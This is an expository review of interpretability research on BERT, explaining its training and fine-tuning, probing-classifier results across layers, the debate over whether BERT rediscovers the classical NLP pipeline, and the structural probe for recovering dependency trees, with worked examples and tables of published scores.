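# What BERT encodes about linguistic structure, and whether fine-tuned models use it

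## How BERT is trained and fine-tuned, and what it means to encode or use linguistic structure

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It takes in a passage of text and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word fragment. It was trained on plain text, with no labels showing which words are nouns, where a clause ends or who did what to whom. Researchers have nonetheless recovered much of that information from the vectors, but they disagree about what this means. A model can carry information about grammar without relying on it. This distinction matters most after BERT has been trained further for a practical task, such as sorting reviews or answering questions.

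### Architecture

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model: BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

BERT first splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". A special token, CLS (for "classification"), goes at the front of every input. A separator token marks the boundary between two passages, so the model can process a pair at once, such as a question and a paragraph. In BERT-base, each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors of 768 numbers, which represent the token itself, its position, and the passage it belongs to. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is much the same in every sentence. Each of the 12 layers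 then revises the vector based on the surrounding words, and the output of a layer is the token's representation at that layer.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention, the core of the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's current vector, a layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in BERT-base. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j in the input, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. If "barks" gives a large weight to "dog", much of the information added to "barks" comes from "dog". Each layer has 12 attention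 heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. The layer then combines the heads' outputs, adds them to the token's old vector and passes the sum through a small network that treats each position separately. In BERT every token can draw on words to its left and right, whereas in OpenAI's GPT, a model from the same year with nearly the same architecture, each token could draw only on what came before it.

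### Pretraining

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks at once. The main task is masked-word prediction, in which the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and the model has to predict the originals from their context. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time, substitutes a random word 10% of the time (as in "my dog is apple"), and leaves the word unchanged 10% of the time. It doesn't always use the mask token because that token never occurs in later use. And because random replacements aren't marked in the input, the model has to maintain a usable contextual vector for every token. An output layer converts the final vector at each picked position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make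 the original word more probable.

Training BERT to predict missing words could teach it some grammar. To fill the gap in "The dogs near the gate ___ hungry", it helps to identify "dogs" rather than "gate" as the subject. But the objective rewards only better predictions, so BERT can learn any regularity that improves them and need not represent a syntax tree.

The other task is next-sentence prediction. The model is given two passages and uses the final CLS vector to classify whether the second follows the first in the source text. Half of the time it does, as "he bought a gallon of milk" might follow "the man went to the store". Otherwise the second passage comes from elsewhere in the corpus. The model reached 97% to 98% accuracy. This task seems to have mattered less. When Devlin and colleagues left it out, accuracy on a standard inference dataset fell from 84.4% to 83.9%, though one question-answering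 task lost 3.5 points. Also restricting the model to left-hand context did much more damage, lowering the score on another question-answering dataset from 87.9 to 77.8. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with the same architecture, dropped next-sentence prediction and trained on roughly ten times more data, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recounts. Masked-word prediction is therefore the likelier source of most of the linguistic structure in BERT's vectors.

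### Fine-tuning and the tasks that test it

Pretrained BERT fills in missing words. To turn it into a classifier, a developer copies the pretrained weights and adds one output layer. For a task with K labels, this layer is a K × 768 matrix W. The input runs through all 12 layers, and the model computes the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ), where C is the final CLS vector. Training on labelled examples then adjusts W and all the pretrained weights together to make the correct label more probable. Devlin and colleagues typically made three passes over the data and needed at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's AI accelerator.

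Fine-tuning BERT-base on a task with three labels adds a classification matrix of 2,304 weights to the 110 million pretrained parameters. The label is the only training signal, so when a simple cue predicts it as well as a syntactic analysis does, the objective does not favour the analysis. The classifier may therefore not use the grammar learned in pretraining, although it was natural to expect that it would.

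An alternative to full fine-tuning is to freeze BERT's weights and train a separate model on its vectors. Devlin and colleagues tried this on named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations. The best frozen version scored 96.1 F1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning (F1 balances missed names against false alarms). So the pretrained vectors already contained most of what the task required, at least in a form that a fairly powerful model could use. Probing also trains a model on frozen vectors, but the model is smaller and predicts a linguistic property.

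Much of the evidence on fine-tuned models comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual English dataset is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. Crowdworkers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Fine-tuned BERT-base correctly labelled 84.6% of test pairs from genres it had trained on. One MNLI premise reads "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and its hypothesis, labelled entailment, is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." Every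 word of this hypothesis except "got" also occurs in the premise. A classifier could reach the right label by matching "got" with "received" and checking who received what, or just by noticing the overlap, a shortcut that later tests found in fine-tuned BERT models.

SQuAD, a question-answering dataset by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), has 107,785 questions about passages from Wikipedia, and every answer is a continuous piece of text from the passage. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage mentions water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD adds two vectors, one for scoring each token as the start of the answer and one for scoring it as the end. BERT-base reached an F1 of 88.5, which here measures the word overlap between predicted and correct answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions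 by hand, 64% differed in syntactic structure from the sentence containing the answer, even when reworded as statements, and a third used synonyms for key words in that sentence. Syntax could therefore help with many SQuAD questions, but the dataset doesn't guarantee that a model needs it.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collected nine English tasks into one benchmark, including MNLI, sentiment in film reviews, paraphrase detection and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT-base averaged 79.6 on eight of them, against 75.1 for GPT. GLUE also has a small hand-made diagnostic set for analysing errors. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The shorter sentence entails the longer one, but not the reverse. The shared words are the same in both directions, so counting them cannot determine the label. The systems that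 Wang and colleagues tested, all older than BERT, handled strong lexical signals well and logical structure badly.

### BERT's place in 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax. BERT accounts for 30% of their results, or 58% with its variants, probably because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. Much of what researchers know about grammar inside Transformers is therefore primarily about BERT.

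The best-known AI systems of 2026 generate text, which BERT does poorly. But encoder models such as BERT remain the right choice when the output is a label, a span or a retrieval score, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. Demand for them is still large. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that BERT-base was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025 from Hugging Face, a public model repository. Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* ranks the lower-case version fifth, with 40.1 million downloads in one month. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found only one text generator among the ten most-downloaded models in a snapshot from 9 July 2026. The others were mostly compact models for embedding, ranking, encoding or classification. These figures count file requests, many of them possibly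 automatic, so they are only a loose guide to actual use.

New encoders also keep appearing, usually with a newer design. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, describes ModernBERT as the de facto basis for encoders in individual languages. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with 512 for BERT. Findings about the 2018 BERT model may not fully apply to these newer encoders.

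### Lexical, syntactic and semantic information

Linguistic information comes at several levels, and a single sentence can illustrate them: "Maria told the bank that she had lost her card."

| Level | Type of information | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Word identity and inflection | "told" is the past tense of "tell" |
| Lexical | Word sense | "bank" means a financial institution, not a riverside |
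| Syntactic | Part of speech | "Maria" is a proper noun, "lost" a verb |
| Syntactic | Constituents | "the bank" is a noun phrase; "that she had lost her card" is a clause |
| Syntactic | Dependency tree | "Maria", "bank" and "lost" depend on "told"; "she", "had" and "card" depend on "lost" |
| Semantic | Semantic roles | Maria is the teller, the bank the recipient, the loss of the card the message |
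| Semantic | Coreference | "she" and "her" refer to Maria |
| Semantic | Entity type | Maria is a person, the bank an organisation |

A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the root. Semantic roles, such as who performs an action, often match syntax but not always. In "The bank was told by Maria", the bank is the grammatical subject, but Maria did the telling. A model that labeled every subject as the doer would mislabel this sentence, although it would usually be right.

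The boundaries between linguistic levels are partly a matter of convention. The GLUE diagnostic set, for instance, groups coreference with relative clauses and the active–passive contrast under predicate-argument structure. The table classes word sense as lexical, although a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which sense of "bank" applies.

### Decodable information and used information

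Information is decodable if a probe, a small model that researchers train on frozen representations, can recover it. Pretrained BERT may not use decodable information to predict words. Researchers can test this directly by removing or altering the information and checking whether the predictions change. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adjusts its weights and gives it a new output, so results for word prediction don't establish what information the classifier uses for its task.

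A model can encode grammatical number without using it. In "The actors in this film ___ wonderful", a probe might well detect from the vector for "actors" that the word is plural. This information is useful for pretraining, where the model predicts missing words, because it determines whether "is" or "are" fits the blank. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, cites experiments in which BERT's predictions respected subject–verb agreement even across a distracting clause. If a developer then fine-tunes the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, the word "wonderful" is enough to label the sentence positive, whether it describes one actor or several. Number could remain decodable in every layer of this classifier and have no effect on its output.

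In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that a model can encode tense even when tense is no help in its training task. They kept only the MNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis both had a main verb in the past tense, so that tense could not help to choose a label. They trained pre-BERT inference models, which condense each sentence into one vector, on these pairs and then probed the vectors for tense. For one recurrent model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the model was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, the figure was 82.9%.

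Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of model on the full dataset but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% with pretrained vectors. BERT starts fine-tuning with far more pretrained information than a set of word vectors contains, so a fine-tuned BERT is, if anything, more likely to retain information of this sort.

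## What probing classifiers find at each layer about syntax and semantics

A probe can recover tense from a sentence vector. Researchers trained probes for many other properties and compared the results across BERT's layers. In 2019, this work suggested that the layers follow the stages of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech to coreference. Later studies found a looser pattern, in which simple information about words is easiest to extract from the lower layers, while syntactic and semantic information overlap across most of the others.

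### How a probing experiment works

To test whether BERT's vectors encode parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which annotators have tagged every word and runs them through pretrained BERT. The weights stay frozen, so training the probe can't add information to the vectors. The researcher saves each word's vector from one layer, trains a probe to predict the tag from it, and scores the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

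A high probe score is hard to interpret on its own. For example, a probe could tag "the" correctly from the word alone, because it is almost always a determiner. Researchers therefore train a second probe on layer 0, the non-contextual vectors that enter BERT's first layer, and treat the difference in scores as the contribution of context. Another baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. It also mixes information from neighbouring words, so comparing it with the trained network isolates what pretraining added. Neither baseline rules out that the probe learned the task from its own training labels, a problem that control tasks and minimum description length address.

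### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed a format called edge probing that fits many linguistic tasks. The probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and must label the span or the relation between the two. For example, given the spans "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", it should label the ice cream as the thing eaten. The probe condenses each span into one vector with a learned weighted average, joins the two vectors end to end, and passes them through a small two-layer network. It has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the wider context must already be in the span's vectors. Because human annotators supply the spans, the scores measure only labelling, which is easier than finding the phrases as well.

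The table gives F1 scores for BERT-base, and brackets mark the relevant spans. Proto-roles are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it is aware of the event or changes state. The Winograd examples contain pronouns that grammar alone can't resolve.

| Task | Example and label | Word vectors alone | All BERT-base layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a global [brand]: noun | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
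| Constituents | it [is a global brand]: verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |
| Dependencies | [Atmosphere] is always [fun]: subject | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Entity type | [Disney]: organisation | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
| Semantic roles | [Mary] [pushed] John: agent | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| Coreference | [Disney] and [it]: same entity | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Coreference, Winograd | [Characters] entertain audiences because [they] want people to be happy: same entity | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 |
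| Proto-roles, news text | [Mary] [pushed] John: aware | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 |
| Proto-roles, web text | as above | 81.7 | 83.8 | 2.1 |
| Relations | the [burst] and the water [pressure]: effect and cause | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 |

Context adds little for parts of speech and entity types because the word alone usually determines the label. The gains are small for proto-roles even though there is room to improve. BERT-base does no better than its word vectors on the Winograd pronouns, given a margin of error of about 3 points. BERT-large scored 61.4, with a margin of about 6 points.

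Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. The semantic-role scores support this: BERT's layers added 18.7 points for core roles, such as who acts and what is acted on, which follow syntax closely, but only 9.5 for non-core roles such as purpose and cause. But ordinary coreference, which counts as semantic, gained as much as dependencies. The large gain on relations also needs caution, because words like "caused" often reveal the relation. In ELMo, a recurrent model from early 2018, giving the baseline information about which words the sentence contained captured over 70% of the full model's benefit.

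Tenney and colleagues ran further controls on ELMo but not on BERT. A copy of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors also beat the word vectors alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full improvement. Giving the baseline probe one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo, and giving it two closed 79%. Much of the information these probes recover therefore comes from nearby words. ELMo also retained some long-distance information, since its F1 on dependencies was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the baselines' scores fell quickly with distance.

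Probing worked best on a learned mixture of all BERT's layers, which averaged 87.3 for BERT-large, compared with 84.2 for the top layer joined to the word vectors. Some of the linguistic information was evidently easier to extract from the lower layers.

### The pipeline result

Traditional language-processing systems often ran a part-of-speech tagger, a parser, an entity recogniser, a semantic-role labeller and a coreference resolver in sequence. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) examined whether the corresponding kinds of information appear in the same order in BERT. They applied edge probing to the 24 layers of frozen BERT-large and measured the depth of each kind in two ways.

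The first measure uses the learned mixture of layers. For each task, the probe's input for a token is

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄),

where hₗ is the token's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor, and the mixing weights sₗ are positive and sum to one. Training sets γ and the weights together with the rest of the probe. A large weight suggests that the layer holds much information relevant to the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights, Σ ℓ·sₗ.

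Tenney, Das and Pavlick's second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If Score(ℓ) is the F1 of the probe that can use layers 0 to ℓ, the gain from layer ℓ is Δₗ = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1). The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains, Σ ℓ·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ, with both sums starting at layer 1. For example, if F1 rises by 10 points at layer 1, by 5 more at layer 11, and nowhere else, the expected layer is (1×10 + 11×5)/15, or about 4.3, even though layer 4 adds nothing to the score.

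Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that part-of-speech tags came earliest in both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed roughly the same order, at similar depths relative to its 12 layers. The mixing weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relations were close to uniform, and scores on these two tasks kept improving through nearly all the layers.

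The two measures gave different absolute depths. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics, with harder examples becoming solvable only in later layers.

The pipeline order is only an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues followed the predictions of probes for successive layers of BERT-base on selected ambiguous sentences. One, about a baseball player, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The lowest layers' probes label "toronto" as a place. According to a poster by Tenney and colleagues, by layer 2 or 3 the role probes identify "toronto" as the thing "smoked", and the entity label then changes from place to organisation (the team) between layers 3 and 7. The semantic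 role therefore became clear before the entity type, the reverse of the pipeline order.

In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the first two words name a television network. Probes on the earliest layers label "today" as a common noun and a date. It becomes a proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and part of an organisation's name in layers 4 to 5, and its role as the agent emerges in layers 6 to 9. This order follows the traditional NLP pipeline. The probes indicate when a label becomes easy to extract. They can't establish that one piece of information caused another to change, because researchers trained them separately and BERT never receives their output. Tenney, Das and Pavlick cautioned that observing a pattern doesn't tell us how the model uses it. Interventions can test this. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from the vectors at a chosen layer.

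### Probes for whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler probes. They trained classifiers to predict ten properties of the whole sentence from the CLS vector at each layer of BERT-base, and did the same for an untrained BERT with random weights. The table lists the best layer for each task and how far pretrained BERT beat the untrained model at that layer, in percentage points.

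| Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Gain over untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 |
| Surface | Which target word occurs | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level constituents | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words are in swapped order | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 |
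| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 |
| Semantic | Whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are in swapped order | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarised their results as surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface tasks fit this summary well. Accuracy on sentence length falls to 69.5% at layer 12, which is 21.4 points below untrained BERT, so pretraining seems to make this information harder to extract from the upper layers. The division between syntax and semantics is much less clear, because all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. For tense, accuracy stays between 89.5% and 90.0%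 from layer 5 to layer 12, so it hardly matters which of these layers scores highest.

Jawahar and colleagues also clustered phrase vectors without using labels. The clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase best at layer 1 and much less well from layer 6 on. They also approximated BERT's sentence vectors by combining word vectors with codes for each word's position. From layer 5 upwards, positions in a syntax tree gave a closer match than left-to-right order or positions in random trees.

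### Why the evidence for a pipeline is weak

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) checked both 2019 results with statistical tests. For the sentence-level probes, they measured how closely the tasks' best layers followed the order surface, syntax, semantics, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.60 for all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the surface tasks. They also agreed with a reviewer that tense and number, which were grouped as semantic, are arguably syntactic or morphological, so the grouping itself is doubtful.

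In edge probing, one measure of depth, the expected layer, correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), while the other, the centre of gravity, correlated only weakly (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer is misleading, because the most semantic tasks are not located at any particular layer. If gains were equal at all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, so a task with evenly spread gains appears deeper than one that improves mostly in the early layers, even if both start improving at layer 1. Gains peaked in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them.

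Niu and colleagues also ranked the layers by gain for each task and computed how strongly the gains favoured the early layers. A higher value means a stronger early concentration:

| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.66 |
| Constituents | 0.41 |
| Dependencies | 0.49 |
| Entity type | 0.38 |
| Semantic roles | 0.33 |
| Coreference | 0.43 |
| Proto-roles | 0.37 |
| Relations | 0.26 |

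The overall trend still follows the order of the pipeline (r = −0.79). But coreference, supposedly a late stage, is concentrated in early layers about as much as constituents are. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data fit a parallel account as well as a pipeline, with surface, syntactic and semantic information all running through the layers together and semantic information spread more evenly.

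A probe called GridLoc learns which layer and which word to weight for each sentence. When it was trained with 20 random seeds, the layer it weighted most heavily changed with the sentence, the seed and the length of training. Averaging over a whole dataset hides this variation. The word it weighted most heavily was much more stable. To predict tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb or its ending at nearly every layer.

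Distance between words is another complication, because a coreference link can span many words while a part-of-speech tag concerns only one. Jawahar and colleagues had already found signs that distance matters when they probed for subject–verb agreement. When no noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, the score was 90.9 at layer 1 and 95.7 at the best layer. With one such noun, it was 40.4 at layer 1 and rose to 75.7 at layer 8. The grammatical property is the same in both cases, but the harder sentences need more layers.

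Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this with seven edge-probing tasks on BERT-base. They grouped the examples by context length, the distance spanned by the words to be labelled. At every length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entity types. But the order reversed when the dependency examples all spanned at least nine tokens and the entity examples three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. Since this is a small fraction, the tasks do differ in depth, but a single published order partly reflects which examples the dataset contains.

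The choice of linguistic theory also affects what probes find. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles under three annotation schemes. PropBank uses numbered roles that are largely independent of the verb, VerbNet uses about 30 general roles such as Agent and Instrument, and FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller. The English sentences were the same for all three, so differences in the text could not explain the results. Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for the phrase whose role the probe had to predict.

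For the phrase being labelled, the semantic role probes mostly relied on the same layers as the dependency labelling probe. For the verb, the English PropBank probe also used those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower ones that were informative about word identity. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning, so identifying the verb helps to choose the role. The German PropBank probe's results were more like FrameNet's, and its labels were converted from FrameNet annotations. A traditional system would also identify the verb's sense before labelling its arguments, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych still saw a pipeline in these subtasks, although semantic roles as a whole have no single depth in the model.

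### What a review of the literature found

Much of this debate rests on a few studies of English BERT. To get a broader view, Graichen and colleagues collected research on Transformers and syntax published up to 31 July 2025 by searching Google Scholar and following citations to and from six earlier reviews. They found 636 candidates and excluded studies of other architectures, studies of encoder-decoder models such as translation models, work that did not test syntax empirically, and theses and blog posts. They coded the remaining 337 on 32 variables, including model, language, method and outcome.

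Of the 147 studies that used probing, 85% recovered syntactic information, while the rest had mixed or negative results. Graichen and colleagues warn that this figure may be inflated because researchers are more likely to publish positive findings. The figure also doesn't reflect how much information each probe recovered. Probing succeeded at similar rates across syntactic phenomena, but tests of the models' outputs found clear differences between phenomena, so a successful probe is a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction.

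Fifty-six studies reported where probes worked best, most often in the middle layers. They usually described syntactic information as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere, and they differed on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to identify the word that each word depends on and found a somewhat earlier peak, in the first half of the layers for most models. Structural probes, which reconstruct whole trees from the vectors, provide more detailed evidence about syntactic information.

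### Syntax and meaning in larger models

Newer models show a similar overlap. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a text-generating model released in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, about 6,000 times as many as BERT-base. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. For each kind of pair, they measured whether sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours in the other, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

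For pairs with the same syntax, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved word order. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again at the very last. So information about meaning built up with depth, as the pipeline account predicts, but syntactic information remained prominent throughout. Two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave qualitatively similar results, although in Gemma the similarity of paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

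Acevedo and colleagues also tried to separate syntactic from semantic information. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence to get a syntactic direction S. They subtracted from each sentence vector X its component along S, leaving X − (X·S / |S|²)S. They did the same for meaning, using the average over translations into six languages. They tested the result with a probe that identifies a sentence's part-of-speech sequence, and with a search that succeeds if the right paraphrase is among the three nearest sentences. The scores are for the best layer in each case.

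| Vectors | Part-of-speech sequence correct | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85% | 85% |
| Syntactic direction removed | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic direction removed | 85% | 66% |

By this test, syntax and meaning are largely separable. On the similarity measure, removing the semantic direction barely affected syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic direction noticeably reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. That explanation fits poorly with the paraphrase search, which improved slightly when syntax was removed. Syntax and meaning thus look more separable by one measure than by the other, and the evidence so far comes from sentences of at most ten words, with part-of-speech sequences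 used as a proxy for full syntactic structure.

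## Recovering syntax trees from word vectors and attention heads

Part-of-speech tags do not show which word depends on which. Edge probes label these links, but only between words that annotators have picked. To recover a whole dependency tree, a probe has to find the links itself. Probes of BERT's word vectors recover about four fifths of the links in newspaper English. Some of BERT's attention heads match a particular grammatical relation, but none contains a full tree. The results from word vectors depend partly on what the words mean and how close together they are.

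### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, described a syntax tree by the distance between each pair of words, meaning the number of links on the path between them. Words at distance 1 are directly linked, so the full set of distances determines the tree. If BERT encodes syntax trees, there may be a way to project its word vectors so that the distances between them match the distances in the tree.

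The structural probe searches for such a projection. It multiplies each word's vector hᵢ by a matrix B and measures the squared distance between the results:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

For BERT-base, B has 768 columns and k rows, so it turns 768 numbers into k. The entries of B are all that the probe learns. Training adjusts them to minimise

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |,

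where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d_T is the tree distance according to human annotators. A sentence has |s|² ordered pairs of words, so dividing by that number stops long sentences from dominating.

This test is demanding because a single matrix has to work for every sentence. As in edge probing, the probe compares two words without access to the rest of the sentence.

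Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix, B, to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates this depth. In any linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent.

### A five-word example

In "The dog I feed barks", the root is "barks". "Dog" depends on "barks", "The" and "feed" depend on "dog", and "I" depends on "feed". Counting links gives these tree distances:

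| | The | dog | I | feed | barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| feed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| barks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Exactly four pairs are at distance 1, and they are the four links of the tree: The–dog, dog–feed, I–feed and dog–barks.

Points with exactly these squared distances exist. Put "dog" at the origin, give each link its own dimension, and move one unit along that dimension to cross the link:

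dog = (0, 0, 0, 0), The = (1, 0, 0, 0), feed = (0, 1, 0, 0), I = (0, 1, 1, 0), barks = (0, 0, 0, 1).

"I" and "barks" differ by one unit in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the table. The same construction works for any tree.

Unsquared distances can't represent even this sentence. "The" and "feed" would each be 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other, so "dog" would have to be the midpoint between them. For the same reason, it would have to be the midpoint between "The" and "barks". That would put "feed" and "barks" at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason open, but this geometry is probably part of the explanation.

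A real probe only approximates the tree distances. Suppose that it produced the following invented values, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| I–feed | 1 | 0.8 |
| The–dog | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog–feed | 1 | 1.2 |
| feed–barks | 2 | 1.4 |
| dog–barks | 1 | 1.6 |
| dog–I | 2 | 1.7 |
| The–feed | 2 | 2.1 |
| The–barks | 2 | 2.3 |
| The–I | 3 | 2.6 |
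| I–barks | 3 | 2.7 |

The ten errors add up to 3.1. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 25, so this sentence contributes 6.2/25, or about 0.25.

To turn the distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go down the sorted list and accept each pair unless earlier links already connect its two words. Here the accepted links are I–feed, The–dog, dog–feed and feed–barks, which connect all five words. The last link is wrong because it attaches "barks" to its neighbour "feed" instead of to "dog".

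The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the annotators' links, excluding punctuation, that appear in the recovered tree. In the example, the recovered tree contains 3 of the 4 links, so its UUAS is 75%. A link's direction and type, such as subject or object, don't affect the score.

### How BERT scored

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English. In the table, distance correlation measures how well the probe ranks the word distances in a sentence (1 is perfect). The last column shows how often the depth probe picks the right root.

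| Input to the probe | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
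| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

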